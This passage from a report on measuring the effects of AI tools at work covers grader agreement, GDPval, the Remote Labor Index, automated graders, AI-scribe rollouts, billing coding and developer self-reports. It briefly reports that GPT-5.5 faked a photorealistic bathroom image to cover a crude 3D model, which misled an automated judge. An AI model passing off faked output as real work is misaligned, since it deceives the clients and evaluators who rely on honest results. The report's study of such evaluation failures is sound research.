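Two graders read each letter separately, which shows how far the marks depend on the reader. Suppose they read 100 letters:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 72 | 8 |
| Grader A fails | 8 | 12 |

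They agree on 84 letters. But each passes 80% of the letters, so they would agree on about 68 even if they marked at random (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

The graders' agreement is halfway between chance and perfect, which is better than the 0.22 to 0.29 among the physicians who rated the Kenyan notes in 2025. A third grader can settle the 16 disputed letters. If most of the disputes concern the same item in the guide, the advice line should rewrite that item and restart the grading.

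### What graders cannot see

Graders who have the client's papers can catch a wrong date, a rule that does not apply or a sum that contradicts those papers, but they cannot tell that a fact is missing if nobody wrote it down. If a tenant tells an adviser that her boiler has been broken since the winter and an AI summary of the call leaves this out, the letter based on that summary may be well argued and still omit her best defence. A grader who has only the summary and the letter will pass it. Giving graders the recordings of some calls would expose such gaps, but it takes much more of their time.

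The file also does not show what the client did next, which seems to have decided which of the Kenyan business owners gained from the advice and which lost. Even an expert's grade of the file is therefore a process measure.

### GDPval: professionals against AI

The best-known blinded review of AI work is GDPval, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built at OpenAI. They asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn real pieces of their work into tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the document or other product the professional delivered. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation rank the unlabeled human and AI versions, which takes more than an hour per comparison.

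In the 2025 paper, graders rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% by December 2025, a result Arora (2025) examines in the blog post *GDPVAL*. An updated set of results puts the top model at roughly 74%. These models are now old. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a much newer model, gives dozens of test scores but none for GDPval.

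A win rate counts every loss equally, so Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts reread the work on which GPT-5 had lost. These experts most often found it usable but weaker than the human version, and in about 23% of ratings they thought the AI's version was better after all. They rated about 29% "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% catastrophic, which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost about six comparisons in ten, so catastrophic work made up nearly 2% of the total, which would matter more to a clinic than the win rate.

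The paper also shows how much checking reduces the gain in speed. GPT-5 finished its tasks 90 times faster than the experts. But if an expert spends an average of 109 minutes reviewing each result, and does the whole job herself whenever the AI's version is worse, she is only 1.12 times faster than she would be without AI. With the older GPT-4o, she would be slower than without AI. The calculation assumes that her review catches every failure. If a firm skips the review, it works faster, but the AI's failures reach its clients.

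### Polish, length and recognisable style

GDPval also suggests that appearance affects expert judgement. GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy and Claude Opus 4.1 on aesthetics, such as page and slide layout. Claude came out ahead overall, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting. A long prompt, mostly about fonts, charts and page layout, raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. Some of that gain may reflect better work, because the prompt also asked for checks on correctness and a client cannot use a slide whose text runs off the page. But a document can also get higher marks for looking better without giving better advice.

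The blinding was also incomplete. The researchers removed model names from the files but did not edit the text, so graders could still notice OpenAI's many dashes, Claude's frequent use of the first person and Grok's occasional mentions of its own name. A grader who recognises AI writing may mark it higher or lower depending on her opinion of AI. An organisation can reduce this problem by putting every file into the same template. Rewriting the prose would hide more, but it could add or remove errors, so it is probably better to ask graders afterwards which files they think AI wrote. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, they may not have been judging the content alone.

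Length can also raise a score. A marking guide that gives a point for each relevant fact favours writers who mention everything, which AI can do easily. OpenAI reports "length-adjusted" scores on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, which makes sense only if longer answers would otherwise have an advantage. The advice line could check whether its AI-drafted letters still score better when it compares letters of similar length. It could also deduct marks for padding, which makes letters harder for clients in debt to read.

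### The Remote Labor Index

GDPval covers office tasks that come with full instructions. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses harder and more varied jobs, mostly ones that freelancers had already completed for pay. Its 240 projects include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work.

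The researchers first tried a detailed scoring guide for each project, but it often failed because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The evaluators now judge the work as a whole and write down their reasons. Scoring guides are better suited to work whose faults can be listed in advance, such as a debt letter, than to work that depends on taste.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, did acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports 41.3% for that model. Fable 5.1, the previous version, had scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 20.8%.

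Better models explain only part of the rise since 2025. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a budget of $50 or $150, and a second AI that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. An organisation that buys the same model without the critic should expect worse results. But one that rejected AI for such work because of Fable 5.1's score would have been relying on a badly outdated result one version later.

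The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept a project. Mazeika and colleagues present this as high reliability, but almost every project failed, and two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree 94% of the time. When the evaluators had to say which of two AI versions was better or call them equal, they agreed only 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on acceptance to fall as the work improved. About two in five of one model's projects now pass, which would lower chance agreement to about 52%, so measuring agreement again would show much more about the evaluators' reliability.

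### What passing says about a deployed service

GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. The two tests use different jobs and standards, so the share of work on which AI matches professionals depends heavily on the test. A law office learns little from either figure unless its work resembles the tasks tested.

Both tests also leave out much of what a service does. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve working with the client or in a team, and projects such as search engine optimisation, whose results take time to appear. GDPval excludes tasks that require confidential personal information, conversation or extensive unwritten knowledge. Its requests normally supply everything the worker needs. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. People who call a debt advice line rarely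 tell the adviser everything relevant, and finding out the rest is a large part of the adviser's job.

A high score is therefore good evidence that a tool can produce an acceptable document from a complete set of facts. It does not show whether the service will collect the right facts, whether busy staff will notice the failures, or whether clients will act on the advice. A score of 41% also does not mean that AI can take over 41% of the work, because someone still has to identify which outputs are acceptable.

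### Automated graders

Expert grading is expensive, so many organisations will want an automated grader, an AI model that scores the quality of work. It can read every file, including the thousands that no expert would read.

Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5 to imitate GDPval's experts. It agreed with an expert 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting a tie as half a disagreement with a win or a loss. Tossing a coin would give about 50% agreement, so the grader was about 16 points above chance and the experts about 21, which makes the grader's margin about a quarter smaller. OpenAI offers the grader but warns that it does not fully replace expert graders.

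The grader was less reliable on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. This is a problem when a company uses its own model to compare its products with a rival's. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI reports 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 60.9% for Claude Fable 5, and it used GPT-5.4 to grade the Claude answers. The difference may be real, but it is small enough that a slight preference for familiar writing could produce it. In the 2025 Kenyan study, OpenAI's models also rated the improvement in notes written with an OpenAI model's help as larger than physicians did.

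A grading model from a different company may still share the writing model's errors. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that when two models from different laboratories failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells evaluation services, and its tasks tested how well agents follow company policies, not how well they grade. Still, a grader that misreads a clause the same way the writer did will miss the mistake.

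The most instructive failure comes from the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. It set the judge's pass mark so that, on four older models, the judge accepted about as much work as the human evaluators did. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| | Human evaluators accept | Automated judge accepts |
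|---|---|---|
| Four older models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But a manager who relied on it would have reported that acceptable work had risen about fivefold or more, when it had only about doubled. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a photorealistic picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. Spotting this requires opening and inspecting the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety thinks AI judges fail here because they, like the AI workers they grade, are poor at operating professional software.

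An automated grader that judged earlier models' work accurately may be misled by better-looking work from newer models. Like any other proxy, it needs to be checked again each time the model being graded changes.

### Correcting many cheap grades with a few expert ones

An automated grader can still be useful if experts measure its error on a sample of files. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with a simple subtraction. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), a growing number of researchers use it to evaluate AI, and *LUCID* (2026) uses the same arrangement of cheap ratings and a few expert labels to check steps of AI reasoning. For work that either passes or fails, the formula is

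corrected pass rate = grader's pass rate on all files − (grader's pass rate on the checked files − experts' pass rate on the checked files)

Suppose the advice line's automated grader passes 92% of 10,000 letters. Experts read 300 of them, chosen at random, and pass 84%, while the grader passes 91% of the same 300. The grader is too generous by 7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is

92% − (91% − 84%) = 85%

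The experts' 84% is already a fair estimate. But the grader passed 91% of the 300 letters and 92% of all the letters, so by its marks the 300 were slightly worse than the rest. The correction raises the estimate by one point to allow for this.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the method is right on average, whatever the grader's bias, and gives its variance. In plainer notation, this is

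variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here p is the grader's pass rate on all n files, and m is the number of files that experts checked. Among those m files, d is the share on which the grader and the experts disagree, and b is the difference between their pass rates. The margin of error for a 95% interval is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

The pass rates alone do not determine d. The grader passed 273 of the 300 letters and the experts passed 252, but the grader may have wrongly passed 21 letters, or wrongly passed 27 and wrongly failed 6. The margin of error depends on which it was:

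| On the 300 checked letters | Disagreements | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader wrongly passes 21, wrongly fails 0 | 7% | 85% | ±2.9 points |
| Grader wrongly passes 27, wrongly fails 6 | 11% | 85% | ±3.7 points |
| Grader wrongly passes 45, wrongly fails 24 | 23% | 85% | ±5.4 points |
| Experts' marks alone, no grader | | 84% | ±4.1 points |

An automated grader with a consistent bias is useful because the bias cancels out. An erratic one can be worse than none, as the third row shows, although a refinement called PPI++ gives the grader's marks less weight when they add little. In the second row, 10,000 automated grades improve the estimate about as much as 76 more expert grades would. Increasing the number of automated grades to 100,000 would barely help, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 300 letters graded by experts. To bring the margin down to 2 points,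 experts would have to read about 1,100 letters, compared with about 1,300 without the automated grader.

The method works only if the choice of letters to check does not depend on their quality. If the experts read the 300 letters that the grader found hardest, and the grader is too generous by 20 points on those, the corrected figure would be 72%, which is far too low. If managers hand over 300 tidy letters on which the grader is only 2 points too generous, the figure would be 90%. The advice line may deliberately check more of the difficult letters if it records each letter's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

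Comparing AI-drafted letters with unaided ones requires a separate expert-checked sample from each group, because the grader's bias may differ between them. Suppose the grader passes 92% of the AI-drafted letters and 88% of the others, but experts find it 7 points too generous to the AI drafts and 1 point too generous to the rest. The corrected rates are then 85% and 87%. With 300 checked letters in each group and margins like the one in the second row, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so neither kind of letter is clearly better.

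The margin of error covers only the chance involved in which letters the experts read. It leaves out the experts' own errors, because the method treats their judgement as the truth when it corrects the grader. If they are swayed by neat layout, or cannot know about the broken boiler, the corrected figure will be wrong in the same way. A different panel might have passed 80% of the same 300 letters instead of 84%, which would lower the estimate to 81%.

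## Billing, speed and outcome records from deployed systems

Experts can grade only a sample of an organisation's work, but its booking systems, billing software and activity logs record almost every case. Researchers can use these records to study an AI tool that an organisation introduced without a trial. They then have to estimate what would have happened without the tool.

### Comparing teams that adopt at different dates

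Most organisations roll out software in stages, which gives researchers a comparison group. Suppose team A gets an AI tool in the spring and team B gets it in the summer. Until summer, B's figures show how much the work would have changed anyway, perhaps because of a flu season. Researchers subtract the change in B from the change in A, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

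Lasting differences between the teams cancel out, so it does not matter if team A's doctors were always faster. But the method assumes that both teams would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the teams' figures moved together before either team adopted the tool.

A staged rollout can still give a misleading estimate of a tool's effect if that effect grows with practice. The invented figures below show the minutes a day that a doctor spends writing notes. This time falls by 4 minutes every quarter for reasons unrelated to AI. The tool saves a further 10 minutes a day in a doctor's first quarter of use and 20 in the second.

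| Quarter | Team A (adopts in quarter 2) | Team B (adopts in quarter 3) | Team C (never adopts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 105 |
| 2 | 86 | 106 | 101 |
| 3 | 72 | 92 | 97 |

Between the first two quarters, A's time falls by 14 minutes and B's by 4, so comparing them correctly gives a saving of 10 minutes. Between quarters 2 and 3, B's time falls by 14 minutes, but A's also falls by 14 because its doctors are still getting better with the tool. A researcher who used A as the comparison group would conclude that the tool did nothing for B. Using team C instead gives the correct figure, 10 minutes. The usual regression for staged rollouts mixes good and bad comparisons, so many researchers now also use an estimator by Callaway and Sant'Anna that compares adopters only with people who have not yet adopted.

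### Scribe records from five hospital systems

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) used difference-in-differences and found half an extra visit a week among users of AI scribes. It followed 8,581 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at five US academic health systems, 1,809 of whom got access to a scribe. The table gives average hours per eight hours of scheduled patients. The adjusted effect accounts for each clinician's baseline, the month and, for the time measures, the number of visits.

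| | Adopters, before and after | Others, before and after | Simple difference | Adjusted effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing notes | 2.68 and 2.57 hours | 2.55 and 2.66 hours | −13 minutes | −16 minutes (−18 to −14) |
| All time in the electronic record | 7.36 and 6.77 hours | 7.03 and 6.87 hours | −26 minutes | −13 minutes (−18 to −9) |
| Work outside scheduled hours | 3.53 and 3.28 hours | 3.53 and 3.50 hours | −13 minutes | −3 minutes (−7 to +0.5) |
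| Visits per week | 28.2 and 26.8 | 26.3 and 24.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 (0.2 to 0.8) |

Average visits fell in both groups. The extra half visit means adopters' visits fell by less than their colleagues'. A manager who watched only the adopters' totals would have seen a decline. The saving in after-hours work is also four times as large in the simple comparison as in the adjusted one, where it may be zero. The simple figures are rough because the "after" period starts when the first clinician in each system adopted the tool, and many others got it later.

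At four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to adopt. The adjustment removes lasting differences, such as adopters already being busier, but not changes that happen to coincide with signing up. A doctor who signs up after an unusually bad month would probably have had an easier next month anyway, and a doctor who is building up a practice would have seen more patients regardless. Rotenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the clinicians who never adopted, which compares early volunteers with later ones, and got similar results. They also found that adopters and others mostly followed similar trends before adoption.

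Case mix can distort comparisons of individual visits. If doctors use the scribe for long, complicated visits and type up the short ones, the scribe will look slow. Rotenstein and colleagues avoided this by counting all the work of anyone who had access, whether or not they used the tool. That makes the average effect smaller, since only about a third of adopters were known to use the scribe for at least half of their visits. These heavy users saved 27 minutes of writing, compared with 10 for the other adopters. The tool may work better with regular use, or the doctors it suited may have kept using it.

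### Time saved on notes and after hours

Writing time fell by about 10%, but total time in the record fell by only 3%. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that doctors spent some of the saved time checking notes or answering patients' messages. The result for after-hours work is fragile, since it became statistically significant when they left out either of two systems or used the Callaway and Sant'Anna estimator. The estimates are most reliable for the first five months after adoption.

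Jefferson Health, a US health system, has published more impressive figures in *NEJM Catalyst*. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that after-hours work fell by up to 16.6%, and that nurse practitioners and other advanced practice providers saved 2.5 times as much time a day as physicians. An "up to" figure is usually the best result among several groups or measures, so the average saving could be much smaller. Closing a chart sooner is also not the same as doing less work, and a doctor can do it by reading the draft less carefully.

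Two randomised trials avoid the bias that arises when physicians choose for themselves whether to use a scribe. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot scribe, the Nabla scribe or their usual way of working for two months. Compared with usual care, time spent in notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla (interval 1.8% to 17.2%) and by 1.7% with DAX, which could be chance. The intervals for the two scribes overlap considerably, so the trial does not show that Nabla is better than DAX. Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If it saved no time in the other visits, it cut note time by about a third in the visits where they used it.

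A trial at UW Health in Wisconsin turned a staged rollout of ambient AI into an experiment by randomising when clinicians started using it. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that 66 clinicians started in three waves of 22, with those still waiting serving as the comparison group. Everyone eventually got the tool, which makes such trials easier for staff to accept. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day, with no loss of note quality.

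These results point to a modest time saving, but its size is uncertain. *Administrative AI* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), cites a saving of about two hours per physician a year at one large medical group. A doctor who saves 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours and sees patients for 24 hours a week would save two hours in under three weeks. Differences in how often doctors use the tool and how researchers measure time may explain the gap. A 2026 review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence of time savings as low certainty, with an interval that includes no effect.

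### Burnout

Doctors who use AI scribes report larger gains in how they feel than in how long they work. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, burnout among 263 clinicians at six health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025) reports that burnout at Mass General Brigham was 21.2 percentage points lower after 84 days. Before-and-after surveys like these have no comparison group, and clinicians who like the tool may be more willing to fill in the follow-up survey.

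The randomised trials also found improvements, though smaller ones. In the trial of DAX and Nabla, physicians using DAX scored their work exhaustion 0.32 points lower than the comparison group on a scale from 0 to 4, and those using Nabla scored it 0.23 points lower. Only the DAX result was clearly distinguishable from chance. The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, so some of the change may come from having received something they wanted. Rebecca Mishuris of Mass General Brigham, one of Rotenstein's co-authors, thinks the time saved is unlikely to fully account for the change in burnout. Doctors may find it a relief to look at the patient instead of the screen, even if they finish work no earlier.

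Patients may benefit if less exhausted doctors make better decisions or stay in the job longer, but none of these studies followed patients. Physicians in the DAX and Nabla trial reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies.

### Visits, coding and revenue

US doctors bill most office visits at one of five levels, and a more complex visit pays more. A fuller note can justify a higher level. Published estimates of the extra revenue differ by a factor of six:

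| Source | Extra revenue per clinician per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | $167 ($87 to $248) | Five systems, compared with colleagues, Medicare prices |
| UCSF | about $254 | One system, compared with colleagues, Medicare prices |
| McLeod Health | $1,004 | One system, in a study of a vendor's product |

The highest figure has been repeated most widely. *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026) quotes it from PHTI's October 2026 report, *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*. PHTI's April report had already cited it from a KLAS Research study of Suki, a company that sells AI scribes. HIT Consultant, a trade news site, names the health system as McLeod Health, where level 4 visits by established patients rose by 7% and level 5 visits by 5%.

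Neither PHTI nor HIT Consultant mentions a comparison group, and a company has an incentive to publicise its most profitable customers. Private insurers also tend to pay more than Medicare, which would raise McLeod's figure relative to the others. The $1,004 may be accurate for McLeod, but the $167 is a better estimate of what another clinic should expect. The two lower estimates are not independent, because UCSF supplied 552 of Rotenstein's 1,809 adopters.

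In the five-system data, extra visits alone could account for the added revenue. Half an extra visit a week is about 2.1 a month, so $167 a month in added revenue works out at $79 per extra visit, roughly the price of an ordinary visit. At UCSF, by contrast, about half of the extra billing units came from higher billing per visit. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and the clinics may have used their scribes differently.

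The industry seems to have less doubt about coding in private. Caroline Pearson, who runs PHTI, told STAT News that investors, insurers and providers at its January 2026 workshop all accepted that scribes raise coding intensity (Trang, 2026). Their opinion is informed, since they had seen their own bills, but it does not show how large the rise is or why it happens.

### Three readings of a higher bill

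A higher bill may mean that the scribe recorded care that doctors already gave but used to leave out of their notes. It may mean that doctors did more for the patient, or that the bill makes the patient look sicker than she is. Each reading predicts different records:

| | Fuller recording | More care | Inflated coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses and visit levels billed | Rise | Rise | Rise |
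| Tests, treatment and time with the patient | No change | Rise | No change |
| Independent check of the added diagnoses | Confirms them | Confirms them | Rejects them |

Insurers have mostly collected data for the middle row. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analysed claims for hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025 for the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers. Complex cases rose from 46.8% to 59.8% of admissions in the tenth of hospitals where they grew fastest, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest.

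The clearest example from Wennberg and colleagues is anaemia from blood loss after childbirth, a diagnosis that raises the payment for a birth. In hospitals where use of this diagnosis grew by more than 30%, the share of maternity admissions with the code rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share with a blood transfusion rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. They call the transfusion rate flat. It rose by half, but it should have tripled too if the extra diagnoses had been as severe as the old ones.

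This makes more care an unlikely explanation, but it does not distinguish fuller recording from inflated coding, because both would increase diagnoses without increasing treatment. Doctors give transfusions only for the more serious cases, so a hospital that started recording real but mild anaemia would produce the same figures. The fast-growing hospitals began at half the others' rate of 7.9%, which suggests that they had been missing cases, but they then rose well past the others, which ended at 8.2%.

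One Blue Cross insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the share of admissions coded for anaemia had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. It found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. This is strong evidence of inflated coding at that system. But the insurer chose an extreme case and did the audit itself, so the result is weak evidence about the typical hospital.

The data do not link any of this directly to AI. The trade publication Digital Health Insights notes that the study did not identify which AI tools hospitals used, if any. In the fast-growing hospitals, more than a third of the rise in complex cases came before October 2023, when few had such tools. HFMA (2026), the hospital finance managers' association, reports that the same research nevertheless put the cost of AI-enabled coding at $2.3 billion over three years. Comparing hospitals that adopted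 the tools at different dates would be a much better test.

A second Blue Cross study, which Reuters reported in September, puts the extra cost at $942 million over 2024 and 2025 (Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Among patients having major bowel surgery, recorded partial blockages rose by 55% and recorded excess acid in the body by 33%. Anaemia diagnoses rose too, but transfusions did not. Blue Cross companies cover more than 100 million people, so the extra cost is less than $5 per member a year.

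Hospitals reply that their patients really are sicker. The American Hospital Association points out in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that the population is ageing, that easier cases have moved to outpatient clinics, and that coding rules have changed. It also accuses insurers of inconsistency, saying they exaggerate how sick their members are when the government pays them more for sicker members. It cites an estimate from Medicare's advisory commission that such coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments.

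Some of this is persuasive, particularly the shift of easy cases out of hospital, which would raise the share of complex admissions without any change in coding. But the association also relies on a 5% rise in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. Hospitals calculate that index from the diagnoses they bill, so inflated coding would raise it too. Software vendors make a different argument, that their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

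The Wisconsin trial of 66 outpatient clinicians offers some support for the vendors, since Consultant360 reports that AI-generated notes led to more accurate diagnosis codes. But a more accurate diagnosis code doesn't show that the visit deserved a higher billing level. UCSF's finding that insurers did not refuse more claims from scribe users is weaker support, because an insurer can pay a claim without reading the notes behind it.

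A better study would randomly assign the scribe to some doctors and not others. Coders who do not know which doctors have it could then listen to recordings of visits in both groups and decide what billing each visit justified. If the scribe group's bills match the recordings and the other group's fall short, the scribe is correcting under-recording. If the scribe group's bills exceed what the recordings justify, the scribe is inflating them. If the scribe group's recordings contain more care than the other group's, doctors with the scribe are doing more. Laboratory results such as haemoglobin would also help, because changes in documentation do not affect them. The University of Minnesota is running a national study of how scribes affect spending, due for completion in December 2026.

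Many insurers already pay for level 4 and 5 visits at one level lower when they are billed unusually often, a difference of about $50 a visit, according to Advisory Board (2026). PHTI warns that such cuts may hurt practices that have not adopted AI, which tend to be small, rural or independent. It also argues that even perfectly accurate coding raises spending if more visits are coded at a higher level and insurers keep paying the same price for that level. Participants at its workshop generally favoured lowering those prices.

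*AI's rocky road in health care* (Owens, 2026) says the October report blames the payment system, arguing that the AI tools that fit fee-for-service payment have spread fastest and are mostly administrative. Scribes fit that description well. A clinic paid by the visit earns more whether scribes improve care or only raise measured output, so we can't tell from its revenue whether patients benefited. The added diagnoses also distort disease-based price indices.

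### Customer support

The best-known study of a staged rollout outside medicine is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It covers 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company, who answered small businesses by text chat. The company gave some of them an assistant that suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. The rollout took place in 2020 and 2021 with a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, so the results describe a very early tool.

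Agents with the AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The share of chats they resolved rose by about one percentage point, and customer ratings hardly changed. The gain was mostly in throughput, with no sign that service got worse for customers on average.

The averages don't show how results differed between agents. Less skilled and less experienced agents became faster and gave better service. The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the best agents' habits to the others, who had more to learn. So if a company sends its hardest cases to its best agents, the answers to those cases could get slightly worse while its average rating stays stable.

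A resolved chat does not guarantee that the customer's software worked the next day, and only some customers leave ratings. *Generative AI in Action* by Ni, Wang and colleagues, a later randomised experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, also tracked whether customers came back with the same problem. Agents with an AI assistant worked faster and got better ratings, but customers returned about as often as before, so they may have liked the service more without having more of their problems solved. The weaker agents gained most, and the quality of the best agents' work fell, which matches the earlier study.

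In both studies a person decided what to send. They are poor evidence about services such as Klarna's, where a chatbot answers customers directly.

### Skills after the AI is switched off

Operating records can also show how AI affects workers' own ability. When the support company's assistant broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than before they got it. They seem to have learned from its suggestions.

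*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. It used records from four Polish centres. At the end of 2021 they introduced AI software for spotting growths in the bowel, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether doctors used it. The study included only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

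Before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding one were still 31% lower after adjustment for patients' characteristics. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software may become less attentive without it.

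The fall is too large to dismiss as chance, but the study had no comparison group of centres that did not adopt AI, so the effect of anything else that changed that winter would be mistaken for an effect of the software. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or more hurried. Patients may also have differed in unrecorded ways.

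Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients when they used AI, compared with 28.4% before they had AI. Randomised trials consistently show that this kind of software raises detection, so a change in patients or workload probably explains at least part of the fall, and loss of skill could explain the rest. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose much skill, but they could quickly form a habit of watching for the software's marker.

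Comparing centres that adopt AI at different dates could settle this fairly easily. If detection without AI falls at each centre soon after it adopts AI, and stays level at centres that have not yet adopted it, workload and season become much less plausible explanations for the fall.

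## Surveys, company accounts and reported failures

A phone system can record how long a caller waited, but only the caller can report whether she felt ignored or ashamed when someone answered. Similarly, only staff can report how tiring a tool is to use. Self-reports are good evidence about such experiences, and about simple facts people are well placed to know, such as whether they had to ring twice. They are much weaker evidence about things people cannot observe, such as how long a job would have taken without AI or whether the advice was right.

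*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports how technical staff at the software company JetBrains rated the coding agents they used, AI programs that write and change code on instruction. Of these staff, 31% said the agents increased their mental load and 51% said the agents reduced it. These ratings were almost unrelated to the hours people thought they had saved (a correlation of 0.11), so a manager who asked only about time would have missed the strain.

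### Developers who thought they were faster

Researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether workers can judge how much time AI saves them (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on software they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

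The measured times were also self-reports, because developers recorded how long they spent on each task. They could apparently report that well enough, but they misjudged how it compared with a version of the task they had never done.

The trial was small and its tools are now old. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial were 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the newcomers were 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower). METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but the first trial still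 shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool helps.

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. One reason may be that people use AI for extra tasks that matter little, such as making an attractive dashboard nobody needs. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains in value. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

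Researchers have also tried to estimate time savings without asking workers. METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 transcripts of its staff's work with a coding agent and estimate how long each task would have taken without the agent. The estimated time savings factor for seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13. These estimates still rely on a guess, made by a model instead of the worker, and they cover only tasks that people chose to give the agent.

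Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output there, though others at METR disagree. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, but AI can change both, making the amount of code a less reliable measure of its value.

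### Work passed on to colleagues

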